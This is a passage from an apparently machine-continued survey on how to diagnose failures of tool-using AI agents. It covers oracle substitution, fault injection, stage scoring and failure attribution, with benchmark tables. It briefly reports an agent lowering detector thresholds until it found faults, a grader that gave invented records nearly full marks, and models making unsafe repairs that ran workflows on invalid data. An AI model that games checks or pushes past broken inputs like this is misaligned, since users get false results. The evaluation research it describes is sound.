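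Wording can also affect whether a model uses a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave six open models the same questions in five wordings. One question asked for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, and the models had a tool that could count them. Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly with four of the wordings. With the fifth, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the prompt already contained the tool's report, it answered correctly with all five.

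Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then measured how much the accuracy gap between two models changed across the wordings. On the molecule questions, the median change was 17 points when models wrote tool calls as plain text, but only 2 points when they received the report without having to ask. Most of the instability came from how often the models called the tool. Tools no longer made the comparisons detectably less stable when the researchers used the models' native call format or a different tool description. The decision whether to call a tool, which looks like orchestration, can therefore depend on the interface.

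The order of the tool descriptions can also matter. When *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) shuffled them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's results hardly changed on tasks where the tools were useful, but changed considerably on the others.

### Faults in longer tasks

Zheng and colleagues' tasks each need only one tool call, and the tools have no logins, usage limits or lasting side effects. This makes errors easier to trace, but the results can't show whether an agent would recover from a fault partway through a long task.

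*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, injecting one fault per run. It compared the environment's final state, such as its files or bookings, with that of an undisturbed run of the same model on the same task.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as an undisturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
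| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |

Two undisturbed runs reached the same final state only 63.3 per cent of the time. With timeouts, the rate was less than 4 points below this baseline, a difference that could be chance. The effect of timeouts could look like a 40-point loss if undisturbed runs were assumed to always match. Only a missing tool clearly changed the outcome.

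The agents often failed to notice wrong values, but these values had little effect on the final state. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent can leave every file and booking correct and still give the user a wrong figure, which alone would make it fail the Danish branch item.

Persistent faults can cause much larger losses. Iannillo and colleagues injected a mix of faults based on their incident data, and most of these faults recurred on every later call. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. They tested two open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the larger one kept no greater share of its undisturbed score. The three harnesses seemed to differ more than the models in how well they tolerated faults, though Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

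Babu and Agrawal (2026) provide more direct evidence that orchestration affects the loss in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*. They tested several recovery policies on the same 100 tasks, with the same tools and faults, and allowed one recovery attempt. Repeating the failed step gave a success rate of 85.3 per cent, making a new plan gave 88.2 per cent, and diagnosing the fault before choosing a remedy gave 94.0 per cent. An agent's score under injected faults therefore partly measures how its orchestration responds to them.

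## Experiments that replace or reassign one component

To find out how many points an agent loses because of one component, an evaluator can do that component's work perfectly and measure how much the score rises. This is called oracle substitution because the replacement comes from someone who already knows the answer. For the Danish branch item, the evaluator could explain what counts as revenue, supply the correct database row, or list the steps in order.

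In the invented example, substituting a perfect interface distinguishes system 1 from system 2 because only system 1 improves. Real substitutions are harder to interpret because whatever the evaluator supplies usually also does some of another component's work.

### Supplying the knowledge

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) divides 80 research problems from mathematics and the natural sciences into 338 steps. For each step, a model has to write a Python function. Scientists also wrote background texts explaining the theory, and an evaluator can include or withhold them. The best score on the 65 test problems was three solved without the background and eight with it.

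Those figures are now far out of date. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, repeated the comparison with newer models on 64 corrected problems:

| Problems solved | With background | Without background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.6% | 65.6% | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 51.6% | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 57.8% | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 78.1% | 46.4% | 31.7 |
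| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 68.8% | 40.6% | 28.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview tie when they have the background but are 11 points apart without it. This is consistent with the two models coding about equally well but differing in knowledge, although 11 points is only about seven problems.

The size of the effect also depends on whether the evaluator counts whole problems or individual steps. A model solves a problem only if it gets every step right, so a few failed steps can make it fail many problems. Withholding the background lowered GPT-5.5's score by 25 points on whole problems but only 12.5 points on individual steps.

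An unreliable grader can hide most of the effect of supplying background knowledge. On the original benchmark, GPT-5.5 was credited with solving only 20.3 per cent of the problems even with the background. Hu, Deng and colleagues found that the tests were rejecting many correct solutions, so poor coding did not explain all the remaining failures, and supplying more knowledge could not have fixed them all.

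On 31 steps, at least two of three leading models failed without the background and passed with it. Some of these failures came from missing knowledge. In one problem, the models didn't know that light scattered straight back transfers twice its momentum. In another, they couldn't reconstruct a long derivation.

Other failures had different causes. One problem specified an unusual version of a method, but all three models used the textbook version. The background helped by repeating what was already in the problem statement. Elsewhere the models chose the right method but made bookkeeping errors, such as halving a half-step twice, and the background served as a check on their code. The gain from supplying "knowledge" therefore comes partly from help with attention and execution.

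The gain from supplying knowledge can also understate how much the model lacked, because the model may not use what it receives. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 102 data-analysis tasks from published research. With three attempts per task, the best agent without expert notes solved 33 tasks, and the best agent with them solved 35. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. Even if it were reliable, it wouldn't prove that the agents already knew enough, since they often failed to use the notes effectively. The notes also included examples of how to use programming tools, so adding them partly changed the tool interface too.

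*Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that gave two models the same knowledge. Agents had to find faults in synthetic recordings of the inside of an electric car. They could run a detector program for each type of fault, but every detector needed thresholds. Without a file of correct thresholds, the agent made up its own and often lowered them until it found something.

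| Score for identifying and locating faults in 50 recordings | Without the file | With the file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The file removed all of Terra's errors but not Luna's, and Luna's scores varied widely from run to run. Luna had the correct thresholds in its workspace, so their absence can't explain its remaining errors. Luna may not have read the file or may not have applied it, because the harness left both steps to the agent.

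### Supplying the tool's output

A search tool's output is convenient to replace because an evaluator can prepare the right documents in advance. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 questions from BrowseComp with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Students checked that the collection contained everything needed to answer each question. It also contains many documents on related subjects that don't help.

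An evaluator can keep the documents fixed and change only the search engine. Chen, Ma and colleagues compared BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings. For two models, they also skipped the search and put the right documents in the prompt.

| | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
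| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

Qwen3-32B answered five out of six of these questions when given the right documents, though an evaluator who tested it only with BM25 might conclude that it can hardly answer them. It trailed GPT-4.1 by 25 points with the better search engine, but by only 10 when the documents were supplied. Up to 6 of those 10 points came from questions whose documents were too long for Qwen3-32B's context window.

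The main problem was that Qwen3-32B barely searched. With the better engine, it averaged 0.9 searches per question, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4.1 and 21.7 for GPT-5. Questions averaged about six relevant documents, and each search returned only five results, so one search would seldom have been enough.

This also shows that the condition in the last column replaces more than the tool's output. An agent that already has the documents doesn't have to write queries, pick out useful results or decide when to stop, all of which are part of orchestration. We therefore can't use GPT-4.1's 58-point gain over the better engine to determine how much a still better engine would help.

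Part of that gain came from the tool interface. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each document, and for 13.5 per cent of the questions, the answer fell outside this preview in every document that contained it. When Chen, Ma and colleagues added a tool for opening whole documents, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4 to 43.6 per cent. Qwen3-32B gained only 1.3 points, as it opened a document for about one question in four.

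The very high scores with supplied documents are also partly due to how the benchmark was built. The new benchmark includes only those of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions that had adequate documents. Some of the excluded questions might have been harder to answer even with good evidence.

The benefit of a better engine also depends on the collection. Chen, Ma and colleagues added millions of unrelated documents, making the collection almost a hundred times larger. Qwen3-32B then scored 5.4 per cent with BM25 and 7.1 per cent with the neural engine. The neural engine still ranked higher, but its advantage had fallen from 6.9 points to 1.7.

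These models date from 2025, but researchers still use the fixed collection. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) replaces the search engine with command-line tools that work directly on the documents. *CORE* (2026) uses all 830 questions, as well as a version that pairs questions from the benchmark with a collection of 553 million documents.

### Supplying the plan

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested plans for an agent in simulated technical support for phones. The agent has to find out why a customer's phone isn't working properly and get it fixed. Some fixes are made in the company's systems, but only the customer can make the ones on the phone itself. Another language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone.

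The researchers ran the same 114 tasks in three modes:

| Mode | What the agent receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The customer's messages | Find the fault, use its own tools and guide the customer |
| No-user | A written summary of the problem, the criteria for success and control of the phone | Find the fault and use all the tools |
| Oracle plan | The correct sequence of tool calls for both sides | Use its own tools and guide the customer through the plan |

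GPT-4.1 solved 34 per cent of the tasks in the default mode, and its success rate was 18 percentage points higher in the no-user mode. For o4-mini, a small reasoning model, the no-user rate was 25 points higher than the default rate. These agents could therefore solve many problems themselves that they couldn't solve by giving instructions to someone else.

The difference reflects more than poor communication. The written summary gives the agent facts it would otherwise have to ask for. Removing the simulated customer also removes its mistakes, which prevented the agent from solving the task in 3 of 50 conversations that people checked. But the agent has more tools to manage without a customer, which could make the task harder.

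The correct plan also improved both models' results, and it helped o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. Barres and colleagues suggest that o4-mini was better at using the plan, but more of its original failures may have come from bad planning, and the comparison doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The plan also replaces more than orchestration, because a list of correct tool calls shows the agent what is wrong with the phone, which is a matter of knowledge, and which tools to use.

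Long tasks remained hard even without a user. Removing the user raised scores by 30 to 40 points on tasks with few actions but by less than 20 on those with many. An average over all tasks hides this difference, and adding longer tasks to the benchmark would lower the average gain, making communication look less important.

Another result suggests that such effects can't simply be added together. Barres and colleagues wrote a second version of the company's policy, with a more detailed procedure for each kind of fault. It helped slightly in the default and no-user modes, but it lowered both models' scores when they also had the correct plan, which helped on its own. The researchers think the extra procedure may have confused agents that already knew what to do.

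### Giving decisions back to the model

Oracle substitution takes work away from the agent, but an evaluator can also give the model work that the harness used to do. Yonghong Zhang and colleagues tried this on ComtradeBench, their benchmark of data collection.

The agent has to download records from a mock trade-statistics service that returns them one page at a time. The service sometimes fails temporarily, repeats records or mixes in rows of totals. A good agent retries failed requests, removes the duplicates and totals, and submits the remaining records.

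In the original version, the harness did all of this, so the models had almost nothing left to get wrong. Claude and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

Yonghong Zhang and colleagues therefore defined three levels of ownership, according to who makes the decisions:

| Level | The harness | The model |
|---|---|---|
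| L0 | Fetches every page, retries, cleans the records and submits them | Fills in a template, such as which query to run |
| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Decides whether to retry or skip after a fault |
| L2 | Only passes on the model's tool calls | Makes every decision, writes out the records and submits them |

L1 isolates one decision, whether to skip, and leaves it to the model. But the models never chose to skip in 120 runs, and all of them retrieved about 83 per cent of the records. A test like this can measure a decision only if the models sometimes make different choices and the choice affects the result.

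The original grader was also a problem, because it checked the form of a submission and the agent's report about it, but not whether the records were right. For example, it compared the number of rows with the number the agent said it had submitted. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

The researchers then tested the old and new harnesses with each of the old and new graders, in a 2 × 2 design. The new grader compares submitted records with the true ones and penalises missing and false records. Seven models attempted one task involving duplicate records five times in each harness.

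| Harness and model | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| L0, each of the seven models | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| L2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| L2, Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| L2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| L2, GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| L2, GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| L2, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| L2, GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Improving only the grader made no difference, because the harness still did the work and all seven models submitted identical files. Changing only the harness spread the scores out, but the differences were misleading. GPT-5 scored well below Claude Sonnet 4.6 although both submitted perfect records, and Llama earned more than half the points with no correct records. The scores separated the models by correctness only when both the harness and the grader changed. Even then, the four strongest models tied because the task was too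 easy for them.

If the harness makes every decision that matters and the grader checks only form, any two models that fill in the template equally well will get the same score. Any difference in quality between them is then non-identifiable, meaning that the data can't determine it. No statistical analysis of the leaderboard can show which model is better, even with more runs, because the scores don't depend on that difference.

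Yonghong Zhang and colleagues derive a rule from it: the harness must leave to the model every decision that the benchmark's designers say they are measuring. If it doesn't, the designers can either hand those decisions over or describe the score as a result for the whole system. The rule applies to orchestration in general. A benchmark can't measure how well a model recovers from errors if the harness does all the retrying. (Their comparison of harnesses on τ-bench can't test this rule directly, because it swapped whole harnesses instead of moving particular decisions.)

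Conversely, if the model makes all the decisions and the grader rewards correct work, a difference in score between models tested under the same conditions reflects a difference in what the models did. The score does not show which ability caused that difference.

In a larger test at L2, with five tasks run ten times each, Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.974, while Llama 3.3 70B and the small Qwen2.5-7B scored zero on every run. Llama retrieved most of the records at L1, where the harness wrote the final file, but submitted an empty file at L2. Qwen2.5-7B never made a valid submission. Their zeros therefore partly reflect failures to submit data, and don't show that the models would have handled duplicates or faults badly.

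A sixth task made this problem worse for every model. It required the agent to write out 750 records at about 54 tokens each, about 40,000 tokens in total, but the harness allowed at most 12,000. The highest possible score was 0.46, and no model exceeded 0.13. Giving the model more decisions had also made it write more, and the amount it had to write determined the score on this task. The researchers left the task out of their averages.

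GPT-4o's failures on the duplicates task had another cause. In a follow-up with 30 runs, it scored 1 in 14 runs and 0 in the other 16. Every run began with a request for page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. The service rejected the request with an error marked as retryable, as it did for temporary faults. In the successful runs, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1, but in the others it kept requesting page 0 until it gave up.

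GPT-4o removed the duplicates perfectly whenever it obtained the records, but someone who saw only its score of 0.400 on the "duplicates" task would probably conclude that it was bad at removing them. The misleading message was an interface fault, and the model's failure to change its approach was an orchestration fault. Correcting either one could have been enough to prevent the failures.

### Gains that depend on the order of repair

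When two components are at fault, a reader may want to know what share of the failures each one causes. Suppose an agent has the faults of both system 1 and system 2, with k = 0.80, i = 0.75 and o = 0.75. It passes 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 45 per cent, of its tool-heavy items.

A perfect interface would raise the agent's score from 45 to 60 per cent, and perfect orchestration alone would also add 15 points. Repairing both would add 35 points, bringing the score to 80 per cent. The extra 5 points come from items on which both components fail, which the agent gets right only when both are repaired. Whichever component the developer repairs second will therefore appear to add 20 points.

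With knowledge included, there are 55 points to explain and three components to share them:

| Component | Gain if repaired first | Gain if repaired last | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.25 | 20 | 15.4 |
| Interface | 15 | 25 | 19.8 |
| Orchestration | 15 | 25 | 19.8 |
| **Sum** | **41.25** | **70** | **55** |

The gains in the first column add up to less than 55 points, and those in the second add up to more. Averaging each gain over all six possible orders gives a total of exactly 55. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint profit among partners. It is a reasonable convention, but there are others, so a claim such as "36 per cent of the failures come from the interface" is clear only if the author says which one applies. A developer choosing a single repair would do better to look at the first column, which shows how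 much each repair would improve the current system.

Repairs can also fix some of the same failures, in which case the one made first gets most of the credit. In the earlier example, one retry raised system 1 from 60 to 75 per cent on tool-heavy items. A perfect interface would then add only 5 points, raising accuracy to 80 per cent. If the developer had perfected the interface first, it would have added 20 points and the retry nothing.

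Results from BrowseComp-Plus show how much the order matters in practice. Chen, Ma and colleagues ran the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B with both search engines at several levels of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised searches per question from about 2 to more than 20.

| gpt-oss-20B | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 4.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 13.4% | 34.6% |

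The better engine added 9.3 points at low effort and 13.5 at high effort. With 830 questions, that difference of about 4 points could be due to chance. For the larger gpt-oss-120B, the better engine added 15.4 points at low effort and 14.2 at high effort, so the order of changing engine and effort hardly mattered.

If the two improvements had multiplied, as in the product k × i × o, gpt-oss-20B would have reached about 69 per cent with both, twice its actual score. One likely reason it didn't is that the improvements overlap, since an agent that searches 20 times can partly make up for a poor search engine. The product can therefore show why an order must be stated, but it can't replace running all four combinations.

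## Scoring each stage and labelling failures in transcripts

Replacing a component requires running the agent again. Evaluators can also learn from existing runs by scoring each stage separately or by reading the transcripts and labelling the cause of each failure.

### Scores for each stage

A stage score records whether one part of a task went right. The Danish branch item has six natural stages:

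| Stage | What the agent has to get right |
|---|---|
| Plan | Query the database, look up the exchange rate, convert, submit |
| Tool choice | The database tool for the revenue, the rate tool for the conversion |
| Arguments | The right branch, the revenue field and `fiscal_year` set to 2024 |
| Execution | The query runs and the correct row comes back |
| Reading of results | The figure is in thousands of kroner |
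| Final answer | The submitted dollar figure is correct |

A stage score shows where an agent failed, but not which component caused the failure. For example, an agent that writes `year` instead of `fiscal_year` fails at the arguments stage. The model may have ignored the tool's description, or the description may have omitted the parameter's name.

Evaluators can report stage scores as unconditional or conditional rates. An unconditional rate is the share of all tasks on which the agent got this stage and every earlier one right. A conditional rate counts only the tasks that reached the stage without an error. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and the evaluator combines tool choice, arguments and execution into "valid calls":

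| Stage | Tasks right | Unconditional rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Valid calls | 72 | 72% | 80% |
| Correct reading of results | 54 | 54% | 75% |
| Final answer | 58 | 58% | |

In 28 of the 46 failures, the agent had already made a mistake before it had the right results to read, so the conditional rate of 75 per cent is a fairer measure of its reading than the low unconditional rate. Reading has the lowest conditional rate of the three stages, which makes it the most promising one to improve. If the other conditional rates stayed the same, perfect reading would raise the 54 successes to 72, perfect calls would raise them to about 68, and perfect planning only to 60. These gains are probably optimistic, because the tasks that an agent fails at one stage tend to be harder at the next.

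The agent also gave 58 right answers, although only 54 runs got every stage right. The other four succeeded by another route, such as a valid plan that the evaluator had not anticipated, or a lucky guess. The final answer therefore can't be scored as one more stage that depends on the earlier ones, because dividing 58 by 54 would give a "conditional rate" of 107 per cent. An evaluator should read those four transcripts, since the stage scoring may be marking good work as wrong.

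Conditional rates can also mislead when evaluators compare agents. Suppose a second agent plans only the 60 easiest tasks correctly and makes valid calls on 54 of them. Its conditional rate for calls is 90 per cent, against 80 for the first agent. But it may be no better at making calls, because it was scored only on easy tasks. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both agents planned correctly, or give both agents a correct plan.

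### FlowBench

A benchmark can avoid this selection problem by preparing the starting material for every stage. Alina Kurjan and Adam Cribbs of the company Entelo Bio did this in *FlowBench*, a 2026 benchmark for bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data with software. They tested 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three times each, on three separately scored tiers. Cribbs gives the results in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*

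| Tier | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, tools named | Arrange the named tools into a workflow | Most models at or near 100% |
| Planning, tools not named | Choose the tools from the biological goal | 44–57% |
| Fault recovery | Handle a broken workflow, and stop if it can't be fixed | Unsafe repairs in 0–50% of unfixable cases |
| Interpretation | Answer questions about finished results | About 74–80% on multiple-choice questions |

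A model that plans badly can still earn full marks for interpretation, because it receives the results of a completed analysis.

The two planning scores suggest that the models can put steps in order but often don't know which tools an analysis needs. This points to a gap in model knowledge more than a problem with orchestration.

The strength of this evidence depends on the grader. A plan passes only if it reproduces one of the toolchains that Kurjan and Cribbs registered in advance. All the models failed on the same block of prompts because they chose a toolchain that was not on the list, and the most expensive models did no better than the cheapest. Cribbs interprets this as a limit that larger models won't overcome. But the same pattern would appear if the list omitted a valid toolchain, or if the stated goal left the choice open. Experts would have to check the rejected plans to determine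 which explanation is right.

In the fault-recovery tier, some inputs were damaged beyond repair, and the only safe response was to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly refused 75 per cent of these cases and never made an unsafe repair. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs in half of them, producing workflows that ran to the end on invalid data. Yet every model declined the unanswerable questions in the interpretation tier, so a model's ability to stop when it should can differ between stages.

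A change in a stage score doesn't always bring a matching change in the outcome. When Kurjan and Cribbs made their harness retry a plan after a validator found problems, the structural completeness of the plans fell by 23.7 points, but the share that passed the grader's rubric stayed flat. An evaluator who reported only completeness would have concluded that the retry did serious harm.

### WildToolBench

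Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) score the course of a task in more detail in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, has 256 conversations with four tasks each. A task may need one tool call, several calls, a clarifying question or just a reply. They tested 57 models, but newer versions have since replaced many of them.

Gemini 2.0 Thinking scored highest on both measures, completing 61.0 per cent of the 1,024 tasks and getting all four tasks right in 14.5 per cent of conversations. The second figure is much lower mostly because it requires four successes in a row. Gemini passed 78, 64, 52 and 50 per cent of the first, second, third and fourth tasks. Multiplying these rates gives 13 per cent, slightly below the actual result.

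For tasks with several tool calls, Yu and colleagues also measured progress. People first marked which calls depend on the results of others. A program then listed every order of calls that respects those dependencies and compared the agent's calls, one at a time, with the list. This gives partial credit for the steps an agent completed before it went wrong.

| | Sequential tasks completed | Mixed tasks completed | Progress through both |
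|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.3% | 25.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 21.4% | 45.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 31.3% | 21.4% | 50.6% |

Mixed tasks combine calls that must follow each other with calls that can run at the same time. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5 completed the same share of both types of task, but GLM-4.5 typically got further before failing. Claude Sonnet 4 finished more tasks than GLM-4.5 but made less progress on average. Which of those two is better depends on whether a half-finished task is useful to the user.

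Yu and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. Refusals made up 25 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Thinking's errors, and wrong tools or missing information made up 8 per cent. For Grok-4 the figures were 4 and 24 per cent, so the two models' developers would have opposite problems to fix.

Such percentages are shares of each model's own errors, so similar percentages can represent different numbers of errors. Wrong argument values account for about 12 per cent of errors for both models, but that is 49 of Gemini's 399 failed tasks and 62 of Grok-4's 511.

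### Valid routes that the evaluator didn't expect

Scoring a stage requires a reference for the correct steps, but an agent may solve the task in a way the reference doesn't include. On the Danish branch item, the agent might find the revenue in the branch's published accounts and never query the database. An evaluator who requires the query would mark a correct run as a failure of tool choice.

Accepting more routes reduces the problem. FlowBench allows several toolchains, and WildToolBench allows any valid order of calls, though the calls themselves are fixed. A call that matches none of the listed paths ends the agent's progress, so the agent can lose credit for everything that follows a harmless extra lookup.

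Another response is to check only the end state, so that agents can take any route. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a benchmark of 516 customer-support and office tasks in which a run passes only if the final database matches a reference database. This check can still be too strict, because it fails an agent that makes the correct decision but records it with nonstandard field values.

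End states also don't show how each stage went, so a good result can follow from unsound steps. In *BioAgent Bench* (2026), leading agents completed standard bioinformatics workflows with high success rates, but they often chose files by shallow rules and checked their inputs poorly, which could cause failures on less tidy data.

Milestones are a compromise in which the evaluator specifies a few intermediate states that every valid run must reach, but leaves the route between them open. For the Danish branch, one milestone could be that the correct revenue figure appears in the context before the agent submits. An agent could meet this milestone using either the database or the published accounts, but one that recalled the correct figure from memory would still fail it.

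Some evaluators undo the benefit of stage scores by merging them again. *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows* (2026) reports separate scores for workflow completion and biological correctness, then combines them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

### Labelling failures by type

Stage scores work only for steps that an evaluator can check against a reference. For other failures, a person or a model has to read the transcript and decide what went wrong. The reviewer may choose a label such as "stopped too early" from a fixed list, or name the step that caused the failure.

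As with injected faults, the visible error may only be a consequence of an earlier one, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling the earliest failure for which the transcript has evidence.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used list of 14 failure types for multi-agent systems, in which several agents pass work to one another. The types include repeating a step, failing to ask for clarification, stopping too early and approving a faulty result.

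Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if two people agree on 94 per cent of labels and chance would produce 50 per cent, kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.88. The human experts reached 0.88, but on only 15 transcripts. A model labelled most of the 1,642 transcripts, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77. These are good results for a difficult task, although people can agree on a label that doesn't describe the cause of the failure.

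The MAST labels in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* are also of limited use for separating the three components of a score. Most of them concern orchestration, and none covers a missing fact or a badly designed tool, so counting them can't show that knowledge failures are rare.

The MAST labels may not suit systems in which each agent keeps its own private context. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies such systems. Three MAST types, including the loss of the conversation history, require a shared process, so they do not arise there. Some of the failures the paper found have no MAST equivalent.

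Labels also turn up in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares how often the label "incorrect verification" applied to failed and successful runs:

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The label is clearly associated with failure, but half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained the same mistake. Finding it in a failed run is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure. An evaluator who labels only failed runs would not see that the mistake is also common in successful ones.

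Different models may also assign different labels to the same run. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional judge models the final response of a multi-agent system and the correct answer, and found that their labels for the detailed cause of failure differed. The judges had little evidence, since the cause often lies in earlier steps that a final response doesn't show.

### Finding the decisive step

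*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is more precise than a label.

The experts spent about 84 hours on this, or 27 minutes per failure. When an agent had searched the web, they had to visit the pages themselves to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their first judgements and settled these by discussion.

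Shaokun Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o find the same agents and steps by three methods. It read the whole transcript at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the transcript contained the error. The table averages each method's results over two sources of systems, with and without access to the correct answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
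|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole transcript at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the step was only 2.6 points better than a random choice, and reading the whole transcript at once was worse. Naming the agent is easier, partly because one agent may act many times, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

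The methods were more useful for overall patterns. In the one system with enough failures to compare, all three correctly identified the agent most often responsible. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, even though many individual diagnoses were wrong.

Methods have improved considerably since then. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the best published results for finding the step. They compare these with simple rules that don't read the transcript at all:

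| Source of the systems in Who&When | Best simple rule | Best published method |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by an algorithm | 16% (always the first step) | 52% |
| Built by hand | 12% (always the last step) | 28% |

The best methods clearly get some useful information from the transcripts, but they are still wrong about roughly half of the failures in the first group and nearly three quarters in the second. None of the original methods exceeded 9 per cent on the hand-built systems, so always naming the last step would have done better.

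Some methods may score higher partly because they learn where the labels tend to fall. *StepFinder* (2026) reports a large improvement over earlier model-based methods on Who&When, but its method uses each step's position and gives more attention to early steps, so part of the improvement could come from position alone.

### Failures without a decisive step

Searching for a decisive step assumes that there is one. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where a run passes if it leaves the database in the right state. They replayed each failed run and checked, after every change the agent made, whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. A step is decisive in this sense if it makes the goal unreachable, such as cancelling a booking that the agent can't restore.

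Only 66 of 596 failures by the small model Llama-3.1-8B contained a decisive step that replay could verify. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still solvable. For these, Naagarajan and Streif adopted the convention of labelling the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. Always naming the last step as decisive matched between 67 and 96 per cent of the labels on three sets of τ-bench failures, but it did little better than chance on failures with a step that replay could verify.

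The share of failures with a verifiable step varies greatly. It was 35 per cent for one set of Llama-3.1-8B failures on airline tasks, zero for Mistral-24B on airline tasks, and 87 per cent for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. A claim that agents "usually fail at step n" may therefore apply only to one model on one benchmark.

Disagreement about the decisive step can also come from different definitions of it. Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model to find the decisive step in one set of airline failures, and it matched 41 per cent of the labels. When they explained that an abandoned task is labelled at the point where the agent gives up, it matched 85 per cent. The model had mostly picked an earlier root cause, which is a reasonable reading of the question.

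### Diagnosis without a list of labels

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, tested how much models rely on being given a list of labels. They gave eight models 400 short transcripts, each with one of nine labels, such as "wrong tool", "misread result" or "no failure". In one condition, the prompt listed the labels. In the other, the model described the problem in its own words, and a program matched the description to a label, using another model where necessary.

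With the list, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. Without it, every model lost between 14 and 40 points and scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Gemma-4-26B, among the best with the list, lost the most. A high score on a labelling test may therefore partly reflect how well a model can choose from a list, which is easier than working out what went wrong.

The loss probably overstates how much worse the diagnoses were. A model may describe the problem correctly in words that match the wrong label, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that this happened for about 3 to 5 per cent of answers. Some transcripts may also fit two labels, in which case the model can see from the list which distinctions the evaluator cares about.

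The test data are a more serious limitation. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the transcripts and the reference labels, and no person checked a sample. Matching the labels therefore partly means matching one model's way of describing errors. Mazaheri and Mazaheri present the experiment as a demonstration of a method, not as a ranking of models.

The models named the exact step where the error occurred in only 9 to 15 per cent of transcripts, but came within one step in 77 to 94 per cent. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect that this gap arose because the models' answers and the labels used different step numbering, or because one referred to the tool call and the other to its result.

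### Knowledge and execution in APEX-Agents

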